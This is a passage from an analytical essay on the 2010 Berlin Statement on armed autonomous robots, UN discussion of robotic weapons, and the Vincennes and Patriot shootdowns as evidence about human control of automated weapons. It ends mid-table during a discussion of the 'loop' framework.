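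The sources give different dates for the vote. ICRAC's page says that the participants endorsed the statement in October 2010. *Expert Workshop on Limiting Armed Tele-Operated and Autonomous Systems* (2010), a copy of the statement posted that December by the Swiss online magazine Untergrund-Blättle, puts the vote on 22 September, the last day of the workshop. Moral Machines' *Call to Establish an Arms Control Regime for Robots* (2010), a blog post of 25 September, already quotes the text, so the wording predates October. The Swiss copy also says that some people had left early and that a list of individual endorsements would follow, so October may be when ICRAC collected the names.

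Of the 21 final signatories, ten were based in Germany, five in the United States, four in Britain, and one each in the Netherlands and Australia. Most were academics, including Armin Krishnan, the four founders, and Lucy Suchman of Lancaster University, who studies how people and machines interact. Nobody signed for a government, an army or the Red Cross. Nobody came from Asia, Africa or Latin America, although most of the people killed by armed drones lived in countries such as Afghanistan and Pakistan.

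Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen signed too, although they had been more cautious than ICRAC about what machines might eventually do. In 2013 they still thought it best never to let a machine decide to use lethal force, but they saw serious difficulties in a blanket ban, particularly in defining autonomy and checking what a machine could do. They suggested starting with a US presidential order limiting what American weapons could do by themselves.

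Ronald Arkin is not among the statement's signatories, although Wallach was in Berlin with him and Allen that week, according to Moral Machines (2010). It is not surprising that Arkin did not sign, because the statement's central principle would have prohibited the kind of robot he was designing.

### What a machine may not do

The Berlin Statement declared that no machine should "control, determine, or decide upon" the use of force in a conflict, but it did not use the word "loop". The signatories did not explain why they had dropped the phrase "in the loop", but it had become less useful to them. As Bowcott reported, manufacturers insisted that there was always a man in the loop, while Sharkey complained that they increasingly talked about a "man on the loop", one person in charge of a whole swarm.

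The three verbs leave less room for such arrangements. When a Phalanx is in automatic mode, the operator can break off an attack, but the computer decides to open fire. The principle therefore prohibits this mode, even with the operator's veto, unless an exception applies. "Determine" might also cover manual mode, in which a person fires the gun. If the operator always follows the computer's recommendation because there is no time to check it, someone could reasonably argue that the computer has determined the outcome.

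Broad verbs also cover weapons that the signatories probably did not mind. A Tomahawk missile controls its own flight to a target that an officer has chosen, and in that sense controls how force is applied. The signatories expected negotiators to write "rigorous and specific definitions" later.

The signatories added that at least one person must be personally responsible and legally accountable for every such decision and its foreseeable consequences. Arkin's design meets this requirement but still breaks the rule against machines deciding, because his software would have recorded who took responsibility for a mission and then let the robot choose when to shoot. The word "foreseeable" protects an officer from blame for something nobody could have predicted. That case worried Sparrow, and the signatories avoided it by prohibiting the machines that would cause it.

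The signatories also argued that armed robots speed up warfare and so undermine "the capacity of human beings to make responsible decisions". On this view, a remotely controlled weapon can harm human judgement even if a person makes every decision to fire.

A footnote lists four kinds of decision that the principle should cover:

- killing a person or using lethal force against one;
- using force that injures or incapacitates a person;
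- starting combat between military units;
- starting a war, whether against a state or a non-state group.

The Mission Statement had covered only the killing of people. Adding force that injures or incapacitates extends the principle to robots armed with tear gas or electric shocks, which police forces as well as armies might buy. The last two items address Altmann's fear of an accidental war. If one uncrewed aircraft shot down another near a border, the incident might start a war, but a rule that covered only killing would not apply because no one had been hurt.

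### Exceptions, and the refusal of military necessity

The same footnote allows that negotiators might make two kinds of exception. One is for automated weapons and security devices that are already customary and have been for a long time. The other is for cases with strong grounds for thinking that people's lives are in immediate danger and that only automation can protect them.

A ship's Phalanx would probably qualify on both grounds, since by 2010 it had been in service for thirty years and it protected a crew from incoming missiles. C-RAM was newer, having been used on land only since 2005, but it protected soldiers from mortar rounds already in the air. These exceptions fix the weakness in the Mission Statement, which seemed to prohibit guns that few people objected to.

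Custom is a poor guide to which weapons are acceptable, however, because old weapons can also be harmful. Anti-personnel mines are a very old form of automation, and they kill people without any human decision at the time. Most countries had already renounced them by treaty, but a state that still used them could appeal to the same wording. That would embarrass ICRAC. A comment on an article about the conference on Left Foot Forward (2010), a British political blog, described Sharkey and his colleagues as viewing autonomous weapons as "advanced land-mines".

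The exception for immediate threats could also widen. A gun that automatically shoots back at a sniper protects the soldiers nearby, and its makers would certainly say that there is no time to ask a human first. Singer expected such weapons to be one of the steps by which humans left the loop.

The signatories seem to have seen part of the danger. They wrote that the world should "categorically reject" the claim that military necessity requires robots to decide for themselves about using violent force to defend themselves and defeat their opponents. In the laws of war, military necessity is the principle that a force may do what it needs to defeat the enemy, unless the law forbids it. Together, the exception and the refusal distinguish between protecting people and protecting machines. The counter-sniper gun may not return fire by itself from an empty robot, but negotiators might allow it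 to do so from a lorry full of soldiers. The distinction makes moral sense, since losing a robot costs money but kills no one, but it would be difficult to apply to a robot patrolling beside soldiers, where the same burst of fire threatens both.

The refusal was also a reply to Thomas Adams and others who thought that faster machines would force people out of the decision. The signatories agreed that waiting for a human would make robots less effective, particularly against other robots, and they welcomed this. If both sides' robots have to wait, neither gains an advantage, and the weapons become less attractive to buy.

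This only works if each side can tell whether the other's robots wait for human approval. The signatories called their principle "verifiable and enforceable". This is the document's least convincing claim, because a government could easily change a robot's software after an inspection. Inspectors might examine records of who approved each shot, but they would need access to another country's military computers.

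### Prohibitions, restrictions and the change from 2009

The Berlin Statement would prohibit the further development, acquisition, deployment and use of armed autonomous robots. It would allow tele-operated weapons but limit their range, payload, endurance and number. Limits on endurance would make it harder to keep armed aircraft circling near a rival's border. Limits on number, set by class and capability, follow older treaties that capped the number of tanks and aircraft.

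Armed machines below a minimum size would also face restrictions, whether or not a person controlled them. Very small weapons are easy to hide and smuggle. Steve Wright of Leeds Metropolitan University, whose workshop talk was to be about terrorists obtaining drones, told Bowcott that it was naive to think only governments would have drones.

| Subject | Mission Statement, 2009 | Berlin Statement, 2010 |
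|---|---|---|
| Support | The four founders, then all ICRAC members | A majority of the workshop, with 21 named endorsers |
| Request | Urgent talks about an arms control regime | Talks about the dangers, and a regime that prohibits some weapons and restricts others |
| Risk of war | Robots may lower the threshold of armed conflict | Robots may speed up war, destabilise regions and encourage kinds of warfare that endanger a state's own citizens |
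| Autonomous weapons | Consider prohibiting development, deployment and use | Prohibit further development, acquisition, deployment and use |
| Decisions closed to machines | Killing people | Killing, injuring or incapacitating people, and starting combat or war |
| Human responsibility | Not mentioned | At least one person responsible and accountable for each decision |
| Exceptions | None | Possible for customary automation and for immediate threats to life |
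| Tele-operated weapons | Called "man in the loop"; limit range, weapons and threatening deployments | Called "tele-operated"; limit range, payload, endurance and numbers |
| Very small armed robots | Not mentioned | Restrict |
| Nuclear weapons | Ban them on unmanned systems | Ban them on new kinds of autonomous or tele-operated systems |
| Space weapons | Prohibit robotic ones | Prohibit robotic ones |
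| Borders | Not mentioned | An uncrewed vehicle has no special right to violate sovereignty |

Some of these changes made the proposals more realistic. The words "new kinds" in the nuclear clause exclude existing missiles, and the exceptions exclude many defensive guns. The Berlin Statement is much stricter on machine decisions. The most serious omission is the clause on threatening deployments, since a limit on endurance does not stop a state from basing aircraft close to a border and launching them in turns.

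The clause on sovereignty referred to the ongoing United States campaign of using drones to kill suspected militants in Pakistan, Yemen and other countries, in which people made the decision to fire. The signatories denied that the absence of a pilot made it any more lawful to enter another country's airspace. But they left targeted killing off their list of things to prohibit or restrict, perhaps because the list covers weapons rather than ways of using them.

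### Mockery and a front page

After the workshop, Sharkey released a press statement that went further on this point than the Berlin text, mentioning restrictions on using Predators and Reapers for targeted killings in countries not at war. He acknowledged disagreement on some issues, but said everyone accepted that the weapons raised ethical and strategic problems and agreed that states had to prevent the indiscriminate use of armed robots.

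*Fruitcake profs demand strict curbs on killer robots* (2010), published by the British technology site The Register, quoted the press statement to ridicule it. It mocked Sharkey's qualifications, Asaro's documentary about love between people and robots, and Sparrow's writing on male pregnancy. It also suggested that "everyone" meant the founders and a few like-minded friends. That was unfair, because some people at the meeting had refused to endorse the text, although the signatories were a narrow circle.

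The article's one serious argument was that armies that gave up drones would go back to crewed bombers and kill more people, citing the bombing of Dresden and Tokyo. This only partly applies to the Berlin Statement, which would limit drones rather than abolish them. It is still a fair challenge to the signatories, who asserted that the long-term risks of these weapons outweighed "whatever short-term benefits they may appear to have" but did not compare drone strikes with the attacks that might replace them.

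The *New York Times* treated the meeting much more respectfully. Its article of 27 November 2010 reported that an international group had called for agreements to limit tele-operated and autonomous weapons. ICRAC's *New York Times* page reproduces the passage, which cites an automatic gun that fires at an attacker sooner than a soldier would, without considering subtle features of the situation. According to Moral Machines' *NY TImes piece on Military Robotics* (2010), the article was on Sunday's front page and also quoted Arkin and Wallach.

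The newspaper somewhat overstated ICRAC's importance. It counted government officials among those calling for agreements, but no one on the published list signed as one. It also attributed the call to ICRAC itself rather than to a majority at a workshop. Still, within fourteen months the committee had gone from being joked about on a robotics blog to appearing on the front page of a leading American newspaper.

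### Philip Alston's report to the United Nations

Philip Alston, an Australian law professor, was the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, an independent expert who investigates unlawful killings and reports to the UN. *Interim report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Alston, 2010) devoted one of its three main parts to robots. The report is dated 23 August, four weeks before the Berlin workshop began, so it was not a response to the workshop. But ICRAC's founders had influenced it as scholars. Alston cited papers by Sharkey, Sparrow and Asaro, as well as the books by Arkin and Singer.

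Alston thought that human-rights organisations had almost entirely neglected the subject. Few of their staff understood the technology, much of the information stayed within military research, and the topic sounded like science fiction. He added that rich countries were developing weapons whose harm would fall mostly on poorer ones.

Unlike the Berlin signatories, he wrote in terms of the loop. He said that people still chose the targets and fired the weapons of existing lethal robots, but that the US Air Force expected humans to be increasingly on the loop. He doubted that anyone could supervise some of these systems effectively. His claim that no armed robot had yet gone beyond partial automation against a target is hard to reconcile with C-RAM, unless mortar rounds do not count as targets.

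He also described two gun systems that guarded borders. Israel had mounted remotely controlled machine guns on watchtowers along the edge of Gaza, and soldiers in a command centre had used them to shoot dozens of alleged terrorists. Under future plans, no human would be involved in identifying, targeting or killing people. South Korea had begun testing a gun tower, the SGR-1, in the demilitarised zone in July 2010. Human operators decided whether to shoot, but according to media reports the tower could also fire by itself.

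Under the Berlin principle, a person could still fire these guns by remote control, but automatic fire at an intruder would be unlawful unless an exception applied. The exceptions would probably not apply, because the guns were too new for automatic fire to be customary and a person walking towards a fence is not necessarily an immediate threat to anyone's life. The statement is therefore fairly clear for a quiet border and becomes uncertain only once shooting has started.

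Alston recommended that the UN Secretary-General bring together military and civilian officials, lawyers, philosophers, scientists and developers to advise on robotic weapons. He wanted the group to consider requiring that robots be at least as safe as comparable crewed weapons, that armies test them before use, and that the robots record their actions so that investigators can examine wrongful killings. The group could also ask whether lethal force "should ever be permitted to be fully automated". ICRAC had already said it should not, but Alston left the question open. Like Arkin, he hoped that robots might help armies comply with the law.

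Alston had left the post by the time the General Assembly's human-rights committee discussed the report on 22 October 2010. His successor Christof Heyns, a South African law professor, presented it, so Reuters' *UN urged to set up panel on ethics of robot weapons* (2010) attributed the call to Heyns. Reuters took the call as an apparent reference to American drone strikes, although the proposed question about automation did not apply to a drone whose crew decided when to fire.

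The UN's summary of the day's meetings, *Past Trends towards Increasing ‘Criminalization’ of Irregular Migration Continue* (2010), records one exchange about robots. Switzerland's representative suggested that it might be possible to build robots more ethical than humans. Heyns replied that such systems would lack human compassion and decision-making, and that an automatic decision to pull the trigger "raises some red lights". A government had thus raised Arkin's hypothesis at a UN meeting, but none took up ICRAC's proposed prohibition in the recorded exchange.

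In 2011, Marchant and colleagues, including Arkin, cited the UN call and the Berlin Statement as signs of growing demand to deal with lethal robots before armies deployed them. They saw broad agreement that discussion should begin, but not on what the rules should be.

### Governments before late 2012

ICRAC wanted states to negotiate, and by this measure it achieved very little in its first three years. Altmann and his co-founders themselves wrote that discussion among governmental bodies began "in earnest" only after November 2012. The important arms-producing states had not started talks on mutual limits, and other governments had not taken the initiative that Altmann had hoped for.

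The committee had more success with people who knew how to put pressure on governments. Several participants in the Berlin workshop became members. Richard Moyes, who had campaigned for the treaties against anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, contacted the founders early on and discussed their concerns with other organisations. In February 2012 Human Rights Watch asked ICRAC how autonomous weapons related to international humanitarian law, and the two began working together.

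That October, Human Rights Watch and ICRAC met in New York with four other groups: Moyes's organisation Article 36, the Dutch peace organisation IKV Pax Christi, the Nobel Women's Initiative, and Pugwash, an association of scientists concerned with disarmament. They decided to form a coalition and campaign for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons. The coalition's stated aim did not include the limits ICRAC wanted on the range and number of remotely controlled aircraft. This narrower aim was easier to explain and would not require the United States to give up weapons it used every week, but it did not address the danger that had most concerned Altmann.

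Human Rights Watch (2013) reported that more than two dozen countries spoke about fully autonomous weapons for the first time at a UN Human Rights Council debate on 29 May 2013, nearly four years after the meeting in Sheffield.

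## Had humans already lost the decision? Aegis, Patriot and studies of operators

ICRAC wanted people to keep the decision to kill, but Singer thought they had already lost much of it, because crews who were formally in the loop did what their computers recommended. His main evidence was two sets of fatal mistakes, by the cruiser USS Vincennes in 1988 and by Patriot missile batteries in 2003, along with studies of people controlling several drones at once. The Vincennes case is by far the easiest to check, because the ship's computers recorded what they detected second by second and investigators compared the recordings with what the crew said.

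### The four modes of Aegis

Aegis connects a warship's radar, computers and missiles so that the crew can follow many aircraft at once and shoot at them quickly. NAVSEA, the US Navy's engineering command, describes it as built around automation that "minimizes operator dependency". Singer lists four modes, which correspond roughly to the three positions a human can have:

| Mode | Division of work | Position of the human |
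|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | People and the system together judge when to shoot and at what | In the loop |
| Automatic special | People set priorities, such as bombers before fighters, and the computer decides how to follow them | On the loop |
| Automatic | People receive the data, but the system works without them | On the loop |
| Casualty | The system does whatever it calculates will keep the ship from being hit | Out of the loop if nobody can override it |

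In the Wilson Quarterly excerpt, Singer writes that the casualty mode operates as if everyone aboard were dead, but that people can override the system in any mode. A surviving sailor at the controls would therefore still be on the loop.

According to Singer, the Vincennes was in semi-automatic mode, which gave the computer the least autonomy. The missiles could not leave the ship until the captain, Will Rogers, turned a key. Humans therefore had full formal control of the decision to fire, even if they had lost it in practice.

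### Seven minutes in the Strait of Hormuz

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airport. The airliner was 27 minutes late and heading towards the ship. According to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988), Rogers decided to fire about seven minutes after the ship's radar detected the airliner. He knew of a possible threat for less than four of those minutes, and spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats.

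The airliner was labelled hostile from the start, because the American command in the Gulf had told its ships to treat every aircraft coming from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy". A crew member checked its transponder, a radio that replies with a code when another station signals it. Any aircraft may reply in mode III, but mode II is military. He saw a mode II code that the navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and announced a possible F-14 over the ship's internal circuit. Someone else then tagged the aircraft as an F-14 on the large screen.

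The recordings contain only a mode III code from the airliner. The investigators thought the military code could have come from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The crew member had selected the airliner on his display, but his equipment kept monitoring the area around the airport for almost 90 seconds because its range setting did not follow the selected aircraft. Atmospheric conditions that day also let signals travel unusually far.

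One officer did suggest to Rogers that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. The crew told the regional commander that they intended to fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. The commander agreed, on condition that they warned it first, but he had no time to check the identification himself. Rogers decided to wait when the aircraft reached 20 nautical miles.

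When the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away, the sailor who passed on tactical information began to report that it was descending, although it was climbing, as it had been since take-off. At 10 nautical miles the recorded altitude was 12,950 feet, but one sailor remembered 7,800 feet and told the investigators he couldn't get the figure out of his mind. Another remembered the same altitude at six miles. The aircraft was at that height shortly afterwards, as it fell, about half a minute after the missiles hit it.

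Rogers turned the key when the aircraft was about ten nautical miles away. The system did not fire immediately. The officer at the air-defence console had been pressing the buttons to assign and engage the target out of order, and the console kept displaying a prompt to select a weapon first. Two missiles left the ship about 17 seconds after Rogers turned the key. They hit the airliner 21 seconds later at 13,500 feet, killing all 290 people aboard.

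### Whom the crew trusted

The investigation found that the computer held the hard data and that people had labeled the airliner an "F-14". The investigators concluded that if Rogers had relied only on what the system generated, he "might not have engaged". Singer gave nearly the opposite account, writing that the computer gave the airliner an icon that made it look like an F-14 and that the crew trusted the computer over the hard data.

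Two other parts of Singer's account need correcting. He says that none of the 18 people in the command crew would challenge the computer, but one officer raised the right possibility, and he was questioning his colleagues' identification rather than the computer. Singer also says the ship had authority to fire without asking more senior officers. The rules did allow a captain to act alone in an emergency, but Rogers's crew asked a senior officer for agreement and got it. Involving him made no difference because everything he knew came from the same mistaken crew.

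Singer does describe a real danger, that people defer to a source they consider reliable. On the Vincennes that source was mostly other people. Rogers's main adviser on air defence passed on the reports of a descent without looking at the display in front of him, which showed the altitude rising. He said he had "no reason to doubt" the men who made the reports.

The design of Aegis made this mistake easier. Rogers and his senior officers followed the battle on large screens that could not show altitude as it changed. Each console showed altitude on a small readout among other numbers, so nobody could see at a glance whether an aircraft was going up or down. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended putting "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen. He also wrote that the navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft.

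The sensor data were less conclusive than Singer suggests. A mode III code is consistent with an airliner, but Iranian military aircraft also used it and sometimes flew along civil routes. Crowe thought the crew would probably have acted the same way without the F-14 report, because the aircraft would still have been an assumed enemy. General George Crist, who headed the US command for the region, thought the report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Since they drew different conclusions from the same evidence, nobody can say with confidence which error led to the passengers' deaths.

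Arkin blamed the disaster partly on people's habit of fitting new information to their expectations. Marchant and colleagues called this "scenario fulfillment", a term also used in the navy's investigation. A psychiatrist and a physiologist whom the investigators consulted thought that the sailor reporting the descent had unconsciously distorted the data to fit an attack by an F-14. The diagnosis is plausible, because the report of a fighter, the intelligence warnings of an attack that weekend and the gun battle all gave reason to expect one. But the two specialists arrived after the hearing had closed, and the investigators also offered simpler explanations. The sailor might have confused distance and altitude on his display, or he might have read out only the distance, which was falling, and his listeners might have taken it for altitude.

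*The Vicennes incident*, a study from the Naval Postgraduate School, examines another possibility, that someone confused two track numbers (the labels ships use for aircraft they are following). The Vincennes first called the airliner 4474, then adopted another ship's number for it, 4131. A British warship soon used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 nautical miles away, so anyone on the Vincennes who called up the old number would then have seen that aircraft's details. The recordings give its speed as 448 knots at one point. Crew members remembered the airliner doing about 445 knots, when it was doing about 380. The similar speeds suggest a mix-up, but a single altitude reading of 11,900 feet does not show whether the other aircraft was descending. The investigators found no case of the data link giving the airliner and another aircraft the same number, but someone could still have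 looked up the old one.

If confused track numbers were to blame, the remedy would be better labelling, whereas stress might call for different training or fewer tasks. In later navy simulations of air defence, researchers varied the workload and the ambiguity of the contacts and recorded what each team member did. Researchers in this programme found both kinds of problem, as people forgot and confused track numbers and also kept their first assessment of a threat when new information contradicted it.

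Dotterway noted in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (1992) that recent studies of the incident had concentrated on how stress affected decisions. The investigation also found problems in how the crew was organised. Rogers had moved air defence coordination away from the officer who normally did it. His chosen adviser also had to talk to headquarters by radio, and the usual position went to someone who had not completed the qualification for it. Adding people to the loop had made it harder to get correct information through, since so many were using the main internal voice circuit that it worked badly and the crew had to switch to another.

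The crew of USS Sides, a nearby frigate without Aegis, did better. Its captain judged the aircraft no threat to his ship, and some of his crew recognised it as an airliner. Less automation may have helped, but the crew also had an easier job, because the Sides was not in the gun battle and the aircraft was not flying towards it.

The investigators worked for the armed forces that had bought the system, which is a reason for caution. Time's *blaming men not machines* reported that navy leaders had feared for the reputation of the already controversial Aegis. But the Sides independently confirmed the climb and the civil transponder code. The early official account also makes it unlikely that the navy designed its story to protect the machine. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first said the aircraft had been diving,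 flying at over 500 miles an hour and outside its air corridor. The investigation contradicted him on all three points.

The investigators could not recover what Rogers, his air-defence adviser and his tactical action officer did at their consoles, so they knew what information the system held but not exactly which parts of it the three officers called up.

Arkin's view that human error was to blame is therefore better supported than Singer's view that the crew trusted a computer too much, but an autonomous Aegis might still have shot down the airliner. The system had no way to recognise an Airbus. If its programmers had copied the navy's rule that aircraft from Iran were assumed enemies, and added a rule to target any enemy that ignored warnings and kept approaching, the computer might have fired too. It would not have made the crew's mistake of thinking the airliner was descending, though,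 so it might not have fired if its rules had required evidence of an attack.

### Patriot and C-RAM

The Patriot shootdowns fit Singer's argument better. In his account, the system classified two allied aircraft as Iraqi rockets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the crews had only seconds to respond, and its classification prevailed over their judgement. If that is right, the mistake began in the computer, and the human veto that was meant to stop it failed.

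Singer does not say which mode the batteries were in, what else the operators could see, or whether anyone doubted the classification, so his account does not show why the crews failed. They may have trusted the machine too much and ignored good contrary evidence, or they may have had only the word "rocket" on a screen and a few seconds to act. In the second case they had no real basis for a decision, and telling them to be more sceptical would hardly have helped. Better identification signals might have, or a rule to hold fire where friendly aircraft were flying. Singer treats the Patriot case as "much the same scenario" as the Vincennes, but on the Vincennes the computer had the better information.

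The army used C-RAM on the assumption that there would be almost no time for human judgement. Singer's claim that the gun fired without human command and the army's account that an operator certified the target first can both be true if certification meant a quick confirmation that few people ever refused to give. In that case the important human decisions came earlier, when engineers specified what counted as a target and officers chose where to put the gun.

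The gun's 70 per cent success rate is a poor measure of the quality of those decisions. It measures how often the gun destroyed what it was meant to hit, not how often it aimed at something else, such as the helicopter it once locked on to. A gun that fired at everything in the sky could still hit most mortar rounds. To judge whether the operator's veto is worth having, we would need to know how often operators stopped the gun and how often they were right to do so.

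### One operator and two aircraft

Singer also cited research on workload, which bears on whether one person can meaningfully supervise several machines. He reported that controlling two drones instead of one reduced operators' performance by an average of 50 per cent. He quoted a NATO study that called the goal of one operator controlling multiple vehicles "at best, very ambitious, and, at worst, improbable to achieve".

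Neither the essay nor the excerpt names the study behind the 50 per cent figure, or gives the number of operators, their task or how the researchers scored it. The meaning of the figure depends heavily on these details. Suppose an operator with one drone finds ten targets an hour. If adding a second drone halves her performance on each aircraft, she finds five with each and still ten in total, so the second drone adds nothing. If it halves her total, she finds only five with both drones together and would do better with one.

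The task matters as well, because steering two aircraft by hand is much harder than watching two that steer themselves. A large loss when steering by hand might be a good reason to automate the flying, but it would not be a reason to automate the shooting. A more relevant experiment would let the aircraft fly themselves, present the operator with a mixture of proper and improper targets, and count the wrong approvals as the number of aircraft rose. The NATO study's full sentence also includes the word "currently", so it was a judgement about the equipment of the time, not about a permanent limit on people.

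Rogers's situation was a severe example of the same problem. He had to deal with the gunboats, a jammed gun, two other ships under his command and an approaching aircraft. When the crew swung the ship round at 30 knots to bring the working gun to bear, books and loose equipment fell off the desks. Rogers could attend to only a few of the contacts, though Aegis could follow them all. This supports Singer's view that supervision can become nominal when one person is responsible for too much, but not his view that the crew trusted the computer.

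### When a veto helps

Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to rely too much on an automated aid, either by following bad advice or by missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. It is hard to decide how much reliance is too much, because an operator who almost never overrules a machine may be negligent or may be using a machine that is almost always right.

Suppose that a computer recommends firing and an operator can stop it. Let m be the share of its recommendations that are wrong, c the share of those wrong ones that the operator stops, and s the share of correct ones that the operator also stops by mistake. The share of cases with a bad outcome is then

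m(1 − c) + (1 − m)s,

compared with m if nobody intervenes. The operator reduces the number of errors only if mc is greater than (1 − m)s.

Suppose a system is wrong in two of every hundred recommendations to fire. An operator who catches one of the two mistakes but also stops five of the 98 correct shots raises the number of bad outcomes from two to six. The operator may still be useful, because saving an aircraft that should not have been attacked is different from letting a real threat through. The veto was well worth having if the aircraft was an airliner with 290 people aboard and the five threats were minor, but not if the threats were missiles aimed at a crowded ship. An army has to decide how to weigh these harms before it can say whether its operators overrule the machine too rarely.

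Accidents can't provide the numbers for this calculation, because they include only the cases where nobody stopped the weapon. The two famous failures show that a human in the loop can fail to prevent a disaster, but not how often one succeeds. According to the Department of Defense investigation, American ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft by radio 150 times in the month before the Vincennes fired. Two of the challenges were to airliners. A challenge could itself be dangerous, as on 8 June, when a British Airways flight nearly collided with another civilian aircraft after turning as an American ship had directed. But most encounters in which a crew looked again and held its fire are never investigated.

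A more recent case shows that blame is still hard to place. On 22 December 2024, during an attack by Houthi drones and cruise missiles, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 fighter over the Red Sea and fired at another. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The ship's strike group had entered the Red Sea a week earlier. The incident had several causes, but Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that investigators found the commanding officer's decision to fire neither "reasonable" nor "prudent" on the information he had.

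In 1988 the investigators had judged that Rogers acted prudently on what his crew told him. The two verdicts differ, but both treat the captain as the person who decided. The Gettysburg finding implies that he had enough information to decide differently, which would make his role more than nominal. It doesn't show whether the navy should give the next captain a more independent machine, a simpler one, or the same machine with better training. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the changes planned after the Vincennes shootdown included modifying the Aegis displays and testing operators psychologically, both of which left the firing key with the captain.

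## Can a machine "decide", and which loop was meant?

Will Rogers decided to fire on the airliner, although his information was false. When a weapon fires because it was programmed to, it is less obvious whose decision that is, or whether anything has decided. ICRAC's founders wrote in 2009 that machines should not decide to kill people. A lawyer who spoke at their Berlin workshop a year later doubted that machines could make decisions at all.

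### Joanne Mariner's objection

Joanne Mariner, a human rights lawyer based in New York, briefed the workshop on the international law that applied to armed drones. In *When Machines Kill*, a column she wrote from Berlin that week, Mariner (2010) asked what it means for a machine to "decide" to kill someone. If a bullet kills a man, nobody thinks the bullet intended it or deserves the blame. She thought the same was true of a drone in Pakistan when a person at a monitor in Langley, Virginia, chose to fire and could see the result.

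Mariner then extended the argument to robots without an operator, which would have no free will and would respond to their sensors as their programmers had specified. People would still control them, but this control would be "non-simultaneous", which might lead to more errors. The robots would not be "deciding" anything, and authority and responsibility would stay with people. She disagreed with the US Air Force, which looked forward to a revolution in the human role in air warfare, and with Sharkey, who warned that people were "sleepwalking" into a world where robots chose whom to kill.

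Mariner still opposed giving robots the power to choose targets. She doubted that machines would be able to tell civilians from combatants even a few decades later. Sharkey makes the same legal objection, though he describes robots as deciding and she does not. The objection depends on the state of the technology. Heller has since argued that critics compare autonomous weapons with an ideal soldier who sees accurately and never panics, and that machines will eventually follow the law better than real soldiers do. If he is right, Mariner's objection will one day no longer apply, but the Berlin principle would still forbid the weapons.

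Her way of speaking is useful because an officer or a manufacturer could use "the robot decided" as an excuse. Michael Robillard similarly observed in *The 'Killer Robots' Are Us*, a *New York Times* opinion article, that blame is hard to divide in any large undertaking, such as those that led to the Challenger disaster or the BP oil spill, and he objected to language that treats killing by robots as a special case. But saying that people remain responsible does not identify which people. Mariner's short column did not address Sparrow's worry about a killing that neither the programmers nor the commander could have foreseen.

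### A rule written before anyone has seen the target

ICRAC has a good reply to Mariner that does not require machines to have free will. The important question is who judges each particular attack.

Suppose engineers program a sentry gun in March to fire on anyone who approaches a fence at night carrying a long metal object. One night in October, a farmer walks past with a spade, and the gun kills him. People chose the rule, as Mariner says, and the shot followed automatically from the rule and the gun's sensor readings. But nobody knew in March what those readings would be, so nobody considered whether this farmer should die.

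The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes the same gap in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. In his view, such a weapon performs complex calculations, with no mystery or self-awareness involved. The calculations depend on images from its camera, which the operator does not have when the weapon sets out.

Mariner's objection applies less to the Berlin Statement than to the 2009 sentence she quoted, because the Statement also forbids machines to "determine" the use of force. A machine can determine something without having a mind, as a thermostat determines when the heating comes on. In the same sense, the sentry gun determined that the farmer would be shot, whether or not it decided to shoot him.

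This reply also explains what is wrong with a landmine, even though nobody claims that a landmine thinks. But it may cover too much. An artillery officer does not know exactly who will be standing where a shell lands half a minute later. The shell differs from the sentry gun in how much can change between the last human judgement and the killing, which is a matter of degree. ICRAC would therefore have to say how long, and over how large an area, one judgement can remain valid. Sharkey had made a start on this when he accepted the BLU-108 because a person chose the small area it would search.

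*Machines Under Command*, an opinion piece in The American Mind, argues that soldiers already fire without asking permission for every shot, because their commander has made the controlling judgement in advance. The commander does this by setting one of three "weapons control statuses". "Weapons hold" allows fire only in self-defence or on a specific order, "weapons tight" only at targets positively identified as hostile, and "weapons free" at anything not positively identified as friendly.

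That is a good argument against requiring a superior to approve each shot, but ICRAC asked only for a person to make the decision. A soldier under "weapons tight" still has to judge whether the man in front of him is hostile. If a program does this instead, the commander's order is the same, but no person makes that judgement.

Mariner also assumed that people know what they have programmed. Wallach (2013), in *Terminating the Terminator*, pointed out that even the designers of complex systems cannot always predict how those systems will behave given an untested combination of inputs. His example was a Global Hawk, a large unarmed reconnaissance drone, that ran off a runway in 1999 and suffered $5.3 million of damage because its operators misunderstood what it was programmed to do. Although the drone had no free will and its program had fixed its behaviour in advance, it still surprised the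 people responsible for it.

### One aircraft, many loops

The word "loop" caused as much confusion as "decide". Official promises to keep a human in the loop seldom specified what the human would do there. *Robo Wars*, a briefing from the Oxford Martin School, reports that the arms company BAE Systems promised always to have a human in the loop of its unmanned aircraft, particularly for any use of weapons. It adds that the operator's stage of involvement in the loop would need to be clarified.

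Marra and McNeil, two recent graduates of Harvard Law School, pointed out in a 2013 article that a machine goes through Boyd's cycle dozens or even thousands of times on a single mission. One pass may end in a left turn and another in a missile launch. Saying that a human is "in the loop" is therefore incomplete unless the speaker names the task and the step.

They replaced the choice between automatic and autonomous with three questions:

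- How often must an operator act for the machine to carry on?
- How well does the machine cope with surroundings that its designers did not anticipate?
- How assertive is it, meaning how far may it change its plan without asking?

They illustrated assertiveness with the example of a robot that finds a boulder in its path. It normally considers only actions with at least a 90 per cent chance of success, but the only way forward is a jump with an 80 per cent chance. An unassertive robot stops and calls for help, while an assertive one lowers its standard and jumps.

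The answers can differ from step to step. For a Predator of 2012 whose crew is following a lorry, they would be roughly these:

| Step | How often the crew acts | Coping with the unexpected | Assertiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
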